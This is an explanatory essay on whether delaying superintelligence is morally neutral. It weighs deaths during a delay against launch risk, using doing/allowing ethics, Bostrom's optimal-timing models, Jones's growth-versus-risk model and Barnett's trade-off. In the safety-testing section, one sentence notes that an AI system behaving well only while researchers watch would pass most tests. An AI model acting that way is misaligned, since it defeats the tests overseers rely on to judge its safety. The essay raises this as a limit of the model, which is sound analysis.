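# Why doing nothing is not neutral while humanity's moral reflection is unfinished

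## Why waiting is a choice with consequences

People have never agreed about what is good. They differ over how much animals matter, whether it is a loss when a happy person is never born, and how far one generation may bind the next. Many expect their own views to change, because views on slavery and the status of women have changed. Moral reflection is the process by which people, alone or as a society, examine, argue over and revise their values. Nobody knows whether or when it will finish.

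Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, puts something like a deadline on this old disagreement. Such a system might cure diseases, run governments, fight wars or settle other planets. The values of whoever directs it, or its own values if nobody does, could shape events for centuries, and later generations might be unable to undo a mistake. So some people propose that humanity wait until its moral reflection has gone further.

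Anyone who recommends waiting is recommending one course of events over others and needs reasons for it, just as people in a hurry do. The proposal appeals partly because it sounds like a refusal to decide, but people go on dying and suffering while others reflect, and AI companies go on building unless somebody stops them.

### Three meanings of waiting

Waiting can mean slowing AI development. Governments could limit the computing power that companies may use, ban some lines of research, or sign a treaty, so that very capable systems arrive later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses their proposal as a foil in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he argues that people now alive would often do better to accept a good deal of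 risk from AI than to forgo its benefits.

Waiting can also mean pausing after a system is built but before anyone deploys it. The developer keeps the system confined and spends months or years testing and repairing it. Bostrom models this period separately from development, on the grounds that researchers can learn things from a finished system that they cannot learn by guessing at a future one. A person could consistently want fast development and then a pause, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends for many settings of the model.

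Waiting can also mean postponing only irreversible decisions, such as sending self-sustaining settlements to other stars. The long reflection, a proposed period of centuries or more in which a secure humanity works out its values first, is one plan of this kind. Medicine need not wait under such a plan, because using a new cancer drug doesn't commit humanity to any view of how the galaxy should be used.

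Slowing or pausing AI development keeps patients waiting for whatever cures superintelligence would bring, while a rule against early space settlement has almost no effect on today's patients. An argument against early settlement therefore does not by itself support a ban on AI research, and today's death toll is no objection to delaying settlement. But postponing only the irreversible decisions assumes that people will still be able to postpone them after superintelligence is launched. If the launch goes badly or gives one group lasting control, the irreversible decision has already happened, which is why some people who care mainly about reflection also want a pause.

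### What goes on in the meantime

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections, gives 172,975 deaths a day, or a little over 63 million a year. The difference is mostly rounding. At the lower rate, about 31 million people would die during a six-month delay and about 620 million during a ten-year delay. The ten-year figure is probably too low, since Our World in Data expects yearly deaths to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages.

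Waiting causes only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented, not every death that happens during the delay. Even if a system worked out a cure for everything in its first week, people would still have to make the treatments, test them and get them to village clinics. So 62 million a year is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the deaths caused by waiting.

While we wait, people also go on living with dementia, depression and chronic pain, and in poverty that shortens their lives. Animals go on suffering on farms and in the wild, and some moral views count this as the larger part of the harm. Humanity remains exposed to catastrophes unrelated to superintelligence, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom expects this danger to grow as other powerful technologies spread, and thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could reduce it.

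The present does not work as a neutral baseline for judging policies here, partly because it includes the deaths and partly because "doing nothing" describes two different policies. For a laboratory with a finished system, doing nothing means leaving it switched off. For a parliament in 2026, it means letting companies carry on, and waiting would take laws, inspectors and probably treaties. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from "when in doubt, do nothing", depending on which policy they have in mind. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that one common mistake is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord also thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible. If so, carrying on is as much a choice as stopping would be.

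### Doing harm and allowing it

One serious reason to think inaction is special is that most people believe harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a harm. *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a paper on how this belief applies to governments, opens by contrasting hitting someone's toe with a mallet and standing by while a heavy jar falls on it. In the standard case, five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over someone who has fallen in the road with a broken leg. Almost everyone says you may not do this, although five deaths are worse than one.

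If doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it, the case for waiting to launch superintelligence begins with an advantage. Old age and disease kill 170,000 people a day without anyone inflicting those deaths, whereas a catastrophic launch would be something that people did to everyone else.

How much the distinction between killing and letting die favors waiting depends on what the distinction amounts to. James Rachels tried to show that it has no moral significance by comparing two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who came to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn answered that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. Quinn's account is the more plausible defense of the distinction, and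 under it the deaths during a delay keep their moral weight. Anyone who waits still needs a good enough reason for not preventing those deaths, and having done nothing is not such a reason.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is harder to apply to whole societies. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule have argued that a government cannot rely on it, because a government is always choosing between packages of policies, and if it knowingly picks the one under which more people die, it harms those people. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* gives a good reply. The driver who stops for the injured person has not killed the five, even though they would have lived if the driver had acted otherwise. The amount of government activity doesn't settle whether a government does harm or allows it, either. Enforcing a pause would take a great deal of activity, but a motorist who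 has mounted the pavement must also act, by turning the wheel, to avoid killing a pedestrian.

So the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to states as well as persons. It is less clear that a pause merely allows harm, because a pause often means that one party stops another from attempting a rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, by Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, discusses such cases. If your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village and you phone to cancel, you have let people die. If a firefighter has put a net under someone falling from a burning building and an enemy pulls it away, that looks like killing. Jeff McMahan explains that withdrawing help counts as merely allowing harm only if the help was yours, and either it was not yet working or it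 needed you to keep it going. A company that shelves its own system resembles the person who phones the accountant. A government that forbids a willing company to launch is interfering with somebody else's help, so it cannot so easily claim that it only allowed harm.

The comparison makes the launch look better than it is, because no net is in place and this one might kill everyone it was supposed to catch. States also forbid people to protect themselves in many other ways, such as by punishing wrongdoers on their own, and the usual defence is that the rule makes everyone safer. A ban on gambling with the whole population's lives could be defended the same way, but only if it did make people safer. Showing that would require the comparison of outcomes that the appeal to inaction was supposed to avoid.

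The driving case fits a launch imperfectly too. The person in the road is certain to die and gains nothing from the rescue, whereas the people a launch would endanger are mostly the same people it might save. Bostrom prefers to compare a launch to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and surgeons do not wrong patients by operating. I think this analogy is weakest on consent, because surgeons ask their patients first and nobody has asked the world's eight billion people.

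Finally, the distinction between doing and allowing harm leads to an absurd conclusion if people apply it to the distant future. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The Paralysis Argument*, start from the fact that ordinary acts have large and unforeseeable effects over the long run. A car journey alters who meets whom and so, eventually, who gets hurt. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, they argue, everyone should try to do as little as possible. One might answer that unforeseeable benefits are just as likely as the harms, but Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, record the reply that doing good has no special moral weight to match that of doing harm. Philosophers who keep the distinction therefore have to limit it somehow, and they should first give up a general preference for passivity about the far future.

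### Bias towards the present, and precaution

Even people who reject the distinction may feel that the status quo deserves the benefit of the doubt. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) collects evidence that this feeling is often mistaken. In one study, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8% preferred the reliable kind. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that both just happened to have the service that suited them.

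Under the reversal test for status quo bias, someone who thinks it would be bad both to raise and to lower a quantity must explain why its present value is the best one, since most values are not. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence, but it also applies to the launch date of superintelligence. Someone who objects both to bringing the launch forward five years and to delaying it five years must explain why the best date is the one to which investment, chip supplies and commercial rivalry are currently leading, since nobody chose that date for its merits.

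Advocates of waiting easily pass this version of the test, since they think later is better. A harder version concerns the deaths that occur during the wait. If medicine had already abolished ageing, and the only way to gain another decade of moral reflection were to bring back 170,000 deaths a day, few people would agree to it. Advocates of waiting then need to explain why they accept the same deaths now. One answer is that bringing the deaths back would be doing harm, and letting them continue is not. Bostrom and Ord's test cannot refute this answer, because they deliberately set such constraints aside and consider only consequences.

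They name other limits to the test. The cost of switching can justify staying put, as it may for the United States and the metric system, and risk can justify it too, if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. They also concede in a footnote that the verdict gets less definite as the proposed change gets larger. Superintelligence is about as large a change as anyone has proposed, so the test shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter.

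The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood", a rule that could easily be applied to superintelligence. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a precautionary rule, taken strictly, forbids everything, including inaction. A regulator who demands very long trials for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but withholds good ones from patients who die in the meantime. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the strict rule seems to give guidance only because people feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received, and so overlook one set of risks.

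Sunstein accepts milder versions of the precautionary principle that match the response to the evidence: more research when the signs of danger are weak, public disclosure when they are stronger, and controls when they are stronger still. Sunstein also thinks unlikely disasters can deserve extremely serious attention, as a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths does. Someone who favours waiting can accept all of this and reply that human extinction is far worse than a delayed medicine and, unlike most of Sunstein's examples, leaves nobody to correct the error. This is a fair reply, and it compares the size of two risks, as Sunstein wants regulators to do.

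### Waiting for agreement

Rozendal (2019) doubts that waiting would even end the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis on whether preventing human extinction is good, Rozendal considers ordinary ways of coping with not knowing what to do, including finding out more and leaving things alone, and concludes that neither frees anyone from the problem.

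Finding out more is slow because nobody knows what the long-term future will contain, and philosophers disagree about how to value it even if they did know. The disagreement is especially stubborn in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, where every known theory has implications that many specialists find unacceptable. Rozendal expects no resolution soon. Doing nothing does not avoid the problem, because moral theories disagree about that too. Inaction on extinction risk may be welcome if the future is likely to be bad, but is horrific if the future is likely to be wonderful. Rozendal concludes that doing nothing should enter the comparison "as just another option we have".

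The second argument seems right. The first works only against people who would wait until moral disagreement ends, since that could take forever. It does not apply to someone who wants twenty years to make some progress, or who only hopes to rule out the worst mistakes. Rozendal's thesis is also about extinction in general, not about when to launch an AI, so it does not settle how much people would learn from a delay of a given length.

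None of this is an argument for going faster. Bostrom's heart patient may be sure that the disease is killing them and still be right to put off the operation until a better surgeon is available, but they have to take the risk of waiting into account. In the same way, the deaths during a delay must be weighed against whatever the delay achieves, and a delay that prevented a catastrophe would do a great deal of good. Bostrom, who leans towards speed, opens the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that other important factors must be included before anyone can say which timeline is best all things considered.

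### Whose losses count

The most important of those factors is which people count. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. If a seventy-year-old woman with heart failure would be saved by a cure that arrives in five years but would die before one that arrives in fifteen, then on this view the longer wait does her grave harm. The happy people who might live on other planets in the year 5000 do not count, because whether they exist depends on what people choose now.

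On the impersonal view, the good lives of merely possible future people also count in full. Suppose everyone alive freely and cheerfully decided to have no children, and the last human beings died content in old age. Perhaps no existing person would be worse off. On the impersonal view, this would still be terrible, because all the good lives that could have followed would never be lived.

Bostrom adopts a narrow person-affecting view that counts only existing people, and leaves the impersonal analysis for another time. This choice greatly affects the result. If only existing people count, the tens of millions who die each year, as the woman of seventy may, are a large part of what is at stake, but if we count everyone who might ever live, a small change in the chance of extinction can outweigh all of those deaths. Neither view alone determines how fast to proceed, because a botched launch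 would also kill people alive today, and during a long delay something else could end humanity before future generations are born.

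## The case for speed: the lives of people now alive

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a hundred years, most of them from diseases of old age. A superintelligence that cured those diseases would give existing people more than any earlier invention has, and anyone who died the year before it arrived would get nothing from it. So if only existing people count, the argument for launching early is strong even when the launch is dangerous. Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument.

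Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play Russian roulette walks away in good health, whereas people who decline superintelligence still die a few decades later. He compares them instead to a heart patient who has perhaps several months left without an operation and many years of better health if it works. Whether and when to have the operation depends on how much the patient minds risk, how much they care about later years, and whether a better surgeon will turn up. Bostrom spends most of his paper putting numbers on these factors.

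The comparison holds only for individuals. Each of us has a fatal condition, but humanity does not, because children replace the people who die. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue can therefore reject the comparison, and much of the criticism of the paper rests on this point. Still, most people care a great deal about whether they and their parents will live, so the argument is worth considering on its own terms.

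### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A failed launch would kill everyone at once. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country (0.05% to 0.08%). At a constant yearly risk, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

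If the probability of failure is x, launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and not launching gives them 40. Launching raises their life expectancy as long as x is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes if nobody launches superintelligence. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%. The yearly chance of dying after a successful launch is m₁, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, the condition gives 97% again. If life after the launch is twice as good, it gives 98.6%.

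Several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. It is, but the result depends on it only weakly. If success gave people 400 years, the break-even risk would be 90%, and if it gave them 10,000 years, 99.6%. Whether medicine would defeat ageing matters much more. In Bostrom's case where people gain only 20 years, and so have 60 left, the break-even risk is 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

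Even a 33% risk is far higher than most people would accept. But these results are about averages, and a person can know that a gamble raises their life expectancy and still sensibly refuse it. The choice is also artificial, because nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence today and giving it up forever.

### How long to wait

In the next model, launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate r as researchers make progress on safety. Meanwhile, people continue to die at the background rate.

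Another year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and so of missing the very long life that might have followed. In return, the launch becomes less likely to kill them. This benefit shrinks over time, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, and cutting a 10% risk by a tenth removes only one. People should wait until the benefit of another year no longer covers its cost. In the appendix to the paper, Bostrom writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date and finds the date at which it peaks. That happens when launch risk has fallen to

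p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose that launch risk is 50% today and r is 0.1, so that the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year. Then p* is 0.0243 divided by 0.125, or about 19%, and the wait is about nine and a half years. Launching immediately would give people an expected 700 years, and launching at the best date would give them about 900. A launch at the best date would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved.

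If safety research went much faster, with r equal to 1, the risk would fall by 63% a year. People should then wait for a much lower risk, about 2.4%, but they would reach it in only three years. If research went much more slowly, with r equal to 0.02, people should launch once the risk is below 54%. It already is, so they should launch immediately, since waiting would achieve too little. Long delays make sense in the model only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. Across the combinations that Bostrom tried, the best delay was usually zero or a single-digit number of years. In one case, where the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, he would never launch.

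The rule won't postpone the launch for ever, though one reader worried that it could give the same wait of several years next year as it does today. The launch risk falls during the wait, so the remaining wait gets shorter. After one year in the first example, the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is eight and a half years. Bostrom does describe another way a launch could be delayed repeatedly. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to prefer waiting a few decades.

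A more serious problem is the model's background mortality of 2.5% a year. About 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8%. The model's figure is higher because it spreads each person's risk evenly over their remaining life, whereas deaths are concentrated in old age and most people now alive are unlikely to die in the next ten years. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average of 40 remaining years. But it makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

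With a death rate of 0.8% in the stopping rule, people in the first example should wait until launch risk is just under 7%, which takes about twenty years instead of nine and a half. In the slow case, the rule now gives a wait of many years instead of an immediate launch. These waits are somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it gets older. Even so, a good part of the urgency in Bostrom's results comes from a simplification rather than from the number of people who are dying.

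### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds several considerations that ordinary people might bring to the decision. The table applies his formulas to the same example, with a starting risk of 50%, r at 0.1 and his figure of 2.5% for background mortality.

| What counts | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% a year | 16% | 11.6 years |
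| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 26% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with life ten times as good after launch | 34% | 4.0 years |
| Life twice as good, with moderate risk aversion | 21% | 8.5 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a year of one's life the further off it is. It delays the launch modestly, because most of the benefit lies far in the future while the danger is near. It has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. Someone who thinks a year at ninety matters as much as a year at forty should not discount, and would keep the 97% figure.

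The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. Even if life became infinitely good, the best wait in this example would still be about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Once the later life is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters. Discounting the future can then favor an earlier launch instead of a later one, since an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

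Risk aversion matters because, as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this by counting each additional year for a little less than the one before. In his middle setting, which comes from studies in health economics, a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as good, so a person would want roughly a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet.

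This mild caution barely weakens the basic argument. Without discounting, it lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to about 93%. But the studies behind it concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value an eighth century of life. Someone who wants to see their grandchildren grow up, but doesn't much care about living to the year 3000, might accept only a much smaller risk than these figures suggest.

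### Pausing with a finished system

The argument so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate whatever stage AI has reached. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once researchers had a finished system to study, partly because they could use its abilities to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then several years at about the pace researchers managed before they had the system. After that, he expects only slow fundamental research to remain.

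The stopping rule shows why this pattern favors a short pause. Suppose a finished system has a launch risk of 20%. If r is 1 during the first year, people should launch only if the risk is below 2.4%, so they should wait. After that year, the risk has fallen to about 7%. If r then drops to 0.05, the threshold rises to 32%, so they should launch. People should stop waiting when progress slows sharply, even if substantial risk remains.

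In Bostrom's full model, which includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also change the pace of development, it is best to speed it up in many scenarios, partly because the quick safety gains come only after the system exists. Hurrying towards a finished system and then pausing can be less risky than spending the same number of years going slowly. This depends on being able to pause, which competitors may not allow.

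Background mortality could also change around the time such a system arrives, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to rise than fall. AI that falls a little short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or help to start a war, while new medicines must go through trials before they reach many people. A rise makes waiting more dangerous and shortens the pause, though doubling background mortality in the model has a fairly small effect.

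A fall in death rates would favor a later launch, even if it were only expected. Suppose doctors became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Bostrom says it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to be alive to see it. Those 50 years of safety research would come with fewer deaths than ten years bring at current rates. Even if people stopped dying, he might still launch before very long, because waiting would delay a better life for them.

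The last model adds safety tests. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely, and they average 50%. Each time researchers cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four times in five. A single test at the outset would lower the estimated risk to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

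With tests available, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that testing always helps on average, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer. The benefit depends on the people in charge being willing to delay after a bad result, and on the tests being accurate. A system that behaved well only while researchers were watching would pass most of the tests, and the model does not account for this.

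Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it. He also says a clumsy attempt at a pause could do more harm than good, and lists many ways one might go wrong.

### Wealth and health in Jones's model

In Bostrom's models, most of the benefit of superintelligence comes from longer life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers the case where people mainly get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal a year later, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people use it. Jones says he made up the 1% for illustration. He asks how long people should keep using the AI.

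The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last one. When it is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however rich a person is. People who get richer also have more to lose by dying. Judging by how people trade money against risk, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Jones shows that people should stop using the AI when this multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this example.

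With a coefficient of 1, the value of life takes 40 years to reach ten. By then people are 55 times richer, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it takes four and a half years, during which people get 57% richer and run a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only five. Life is already worth more than that, so nobody should use the AI at all.

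Jones uses his second model to ask how large a single risk of extinction people should accept at the outset. He compares an AI that only speeds up growth with one that also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
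| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For people with a coefficient of 2 or 3, economic growth justifies very little danger. Even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 1.9% to 2.6% when the coefficient is 3. Longer life is different because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". A person accepts some risk of dying in a catastrophe in exchange for a larger reduction in the risk of dying from other causes, so the limit on the value of money doesn't matter.

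In both Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, the case for speed therefore depends heavily on superintelligence making people live much longer. If it made them rich without doing so, cautious people should accept a risk of only a few percent. Even when mortality does fall, Jones's thresholds are far below Bostrom's 97%, mostly because Jones assumes that lives become twice as long, not 35 times as long, and because he discounts the future.

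But the two models count different people. Jones includes people not yet born and assumes that births continue at a fixed rate. When he discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk with halved mortality rises above 90%, partly because longer lives make the population larger. That result doesn't apply for someone who cares only about existing people. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

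Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall. Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model in a summary and extension with the same title, *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a programming error had made the original code miss the best answers. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some settings where the published table had not shown it.

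### Barnett's rate of exchange

These models need many inputs, and most people cannot state their coefficient of risk aversion. Matthew Barnett, who favors accelerating AI, has described the choice more simply. He would accept a year's delay to lower the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that decade.

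Barnett has a financial interest in the question because he co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and described a future of abundance that they want to bring about "as soon as possible". Fortune reported when the company started that Barnett had earlier worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. None of this makes his two judgments wrong, and anyone can check them.

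With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At current death rates, a year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives. A one-year delay that cuts the risk by 10 points is therefore clearly worthwhile, since it prevents 800 million expected deaths. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by 1 point would prevent only 80 million expected deaths and lose up to about 620 million lives, so it clearly isn't justified. Delay breaks even when each year of it reduces extinction risk by a little under 0.8 percentage points.

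Counting deaths leaves out how much life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child. This makes no difference if superintelligence would abolish ageing, since everyone who died would lose centuries, but it matters if the medical gains are small. Suppose that in an extinction the average person loses 40 years plus whatever AI would have added, and that someone who dies during a delay loses only what AI would have added. Then a decade's delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worthwhile if AI would have added less than about six years per person. It is also worthwhile if an earlier launch would have prevented fewer than about one in eight of that decade's deaths.

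Barnett chose easy examples that are far from the break-even point, but most real proposals are closer to it. Suppose someone thinks that launch risk is 20% and that each year of research would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. The first year of delay would lower the risk by two percentage points, well above the break-even rate. Even if this person cares only about existing people, they should keep waiting until the risk falls to about 8%. Barnett reaches a different conclusion because he thinks extinction risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, cars and anaesthesia got safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong. So his case for speed depends mainly on his beliefs about AI risk, and someone who accepts all his arithmetic could still favor a long pause.

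### What the models leave out

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's models is that they give no weight to future people. This surprised many readers, because his 2003 work on the value of humanity's future in space is a main source of the opposite view. One such reader, the mathematician Olle Häggström, complains in *Full speed ahead!* of a "single-minded focus on people alive today" and calls Bostrom's explicit statement of the restriction a kind of deniability clause.

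Another critic argued that the same reasoning would have led any earlier generation to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived. This is a good objection to using the narrow view on its own. An earlier generation would have needed a real chance of success for the gamble to be worth taking on this view, but at a 97% threshold a small chance would have been enough.

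The conclusion is also sensitive to even a little concern for posterity. One reader proposed considering people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk and r at 0.1, they would wait about twenty years instead of nine and a half, and would launch at a risk of about 7% instead of 19%. They lose so little by waiting because expected life changes slowly near the launch date that maximizes it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that actors who valued only their own survival should accept larger ones.

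Bostrom has replied to these complaints, in discussions with readers, that the person-affecting stance is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory a person takes seriously has some seats. Philosophers normally work out what one theory implies before combining it with others, and Bostrom is entitled to do so. But readers who give any weight to future people cannot simply use his dates.

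A separate objection is that existing people want things besides more years of good life for themselves. Parents want their children to grow up, many people want humanity to survive after they are dead, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Häggström thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and would probably find the question absurd. If he is right, people with the interests the models describe are rarer than Bostrom's framing suggests.

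Bostrom's paper considers love for other people. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also says that AI could explain the world to us better than we understand it now. He agrees that a full analysis would have to include people's wish that the world not end. He adds that governments behave more as though they cared about current citizens than as though they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change.

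That last observation is true, but it doesn't help his argument much. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still be horrified by the idea of there being none. Concern for one's family doesn't cancel out as he suggests, either. A launch that goes wrong kills the grandmother and the grandchildren together, and many people would find this far worse than the grandmother dying in old age with her family around her.

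Critics also point out that AI is not the only possible route to longer life. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and some people hope that future technology could revive patients whose brains doctors had preserved at death. Bostrom says that a large fall in mortality could push the best launch date back considerably, but he never estimates how likely such a fall is. He replies that progress against ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone chooses preservation even though existing methods may already be good enough. He thinks better longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the loss of life from waiting, and that AI short of superintelligence might help to produce it. He takes this as another reason for any pause to come late.

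There is also a gap between a model's result and advice about what to do. A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that launch risk can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life therefore scores the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everybody would call the first an atrocity, and the second is worse if you care at all about future generations, because it may leave no survivors to have children.

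Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and he built the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. But the objection applies to the later models too. In the first worked example, the best launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone, and in the model this is no worse than certainly killing 19% of them.

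Bostrom warns in the paper that its analysis does not support any particular policy, but his wording is not always so careful. The working paper says it is "clear" that people alive today would have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence came reasonably soon, whereas the version he posted for discussion calls this "plausible". In the conclusions, he calls the surgery analogy the appropriate one without repeating that it depends on counting only existing people. When a reader predicted that people would quote the slogan and the analogy and forget the assumptions, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other work. Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent, and says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

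## The case for safety over speed: the size of the future

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people who are already alive. The best-known argument for counting everyone who might ever live is also his, from *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argues that stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses it, and that an advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living good lives. Until humanity settles space, an enormous number of these lives never happen. Astronomical waste is the value lost with each moment of delay.

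### How many lives a delay costs

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer running on a star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly would add little. A computer at each star could therefore simulate 10²⁵ people at once, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each of them lives for a hundred years, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so that is around 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

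Readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person can use his second estimate. It supposes that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, or 10²³ in the supercluster. A century's delay then means 10²³ fewer lives. That is about 3 × 10¹³ for each second of delay, or some four thousand times the Earth's present population.

These numbers are rough, but Bostrom's argument requires only that they be huge. He mentions an estimate a hundred million times higher than his first one, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could use all the energy now going to waste. He also assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because most people think present lives are worth living. People who expect a larger future to contain more suffering reject this assumption.

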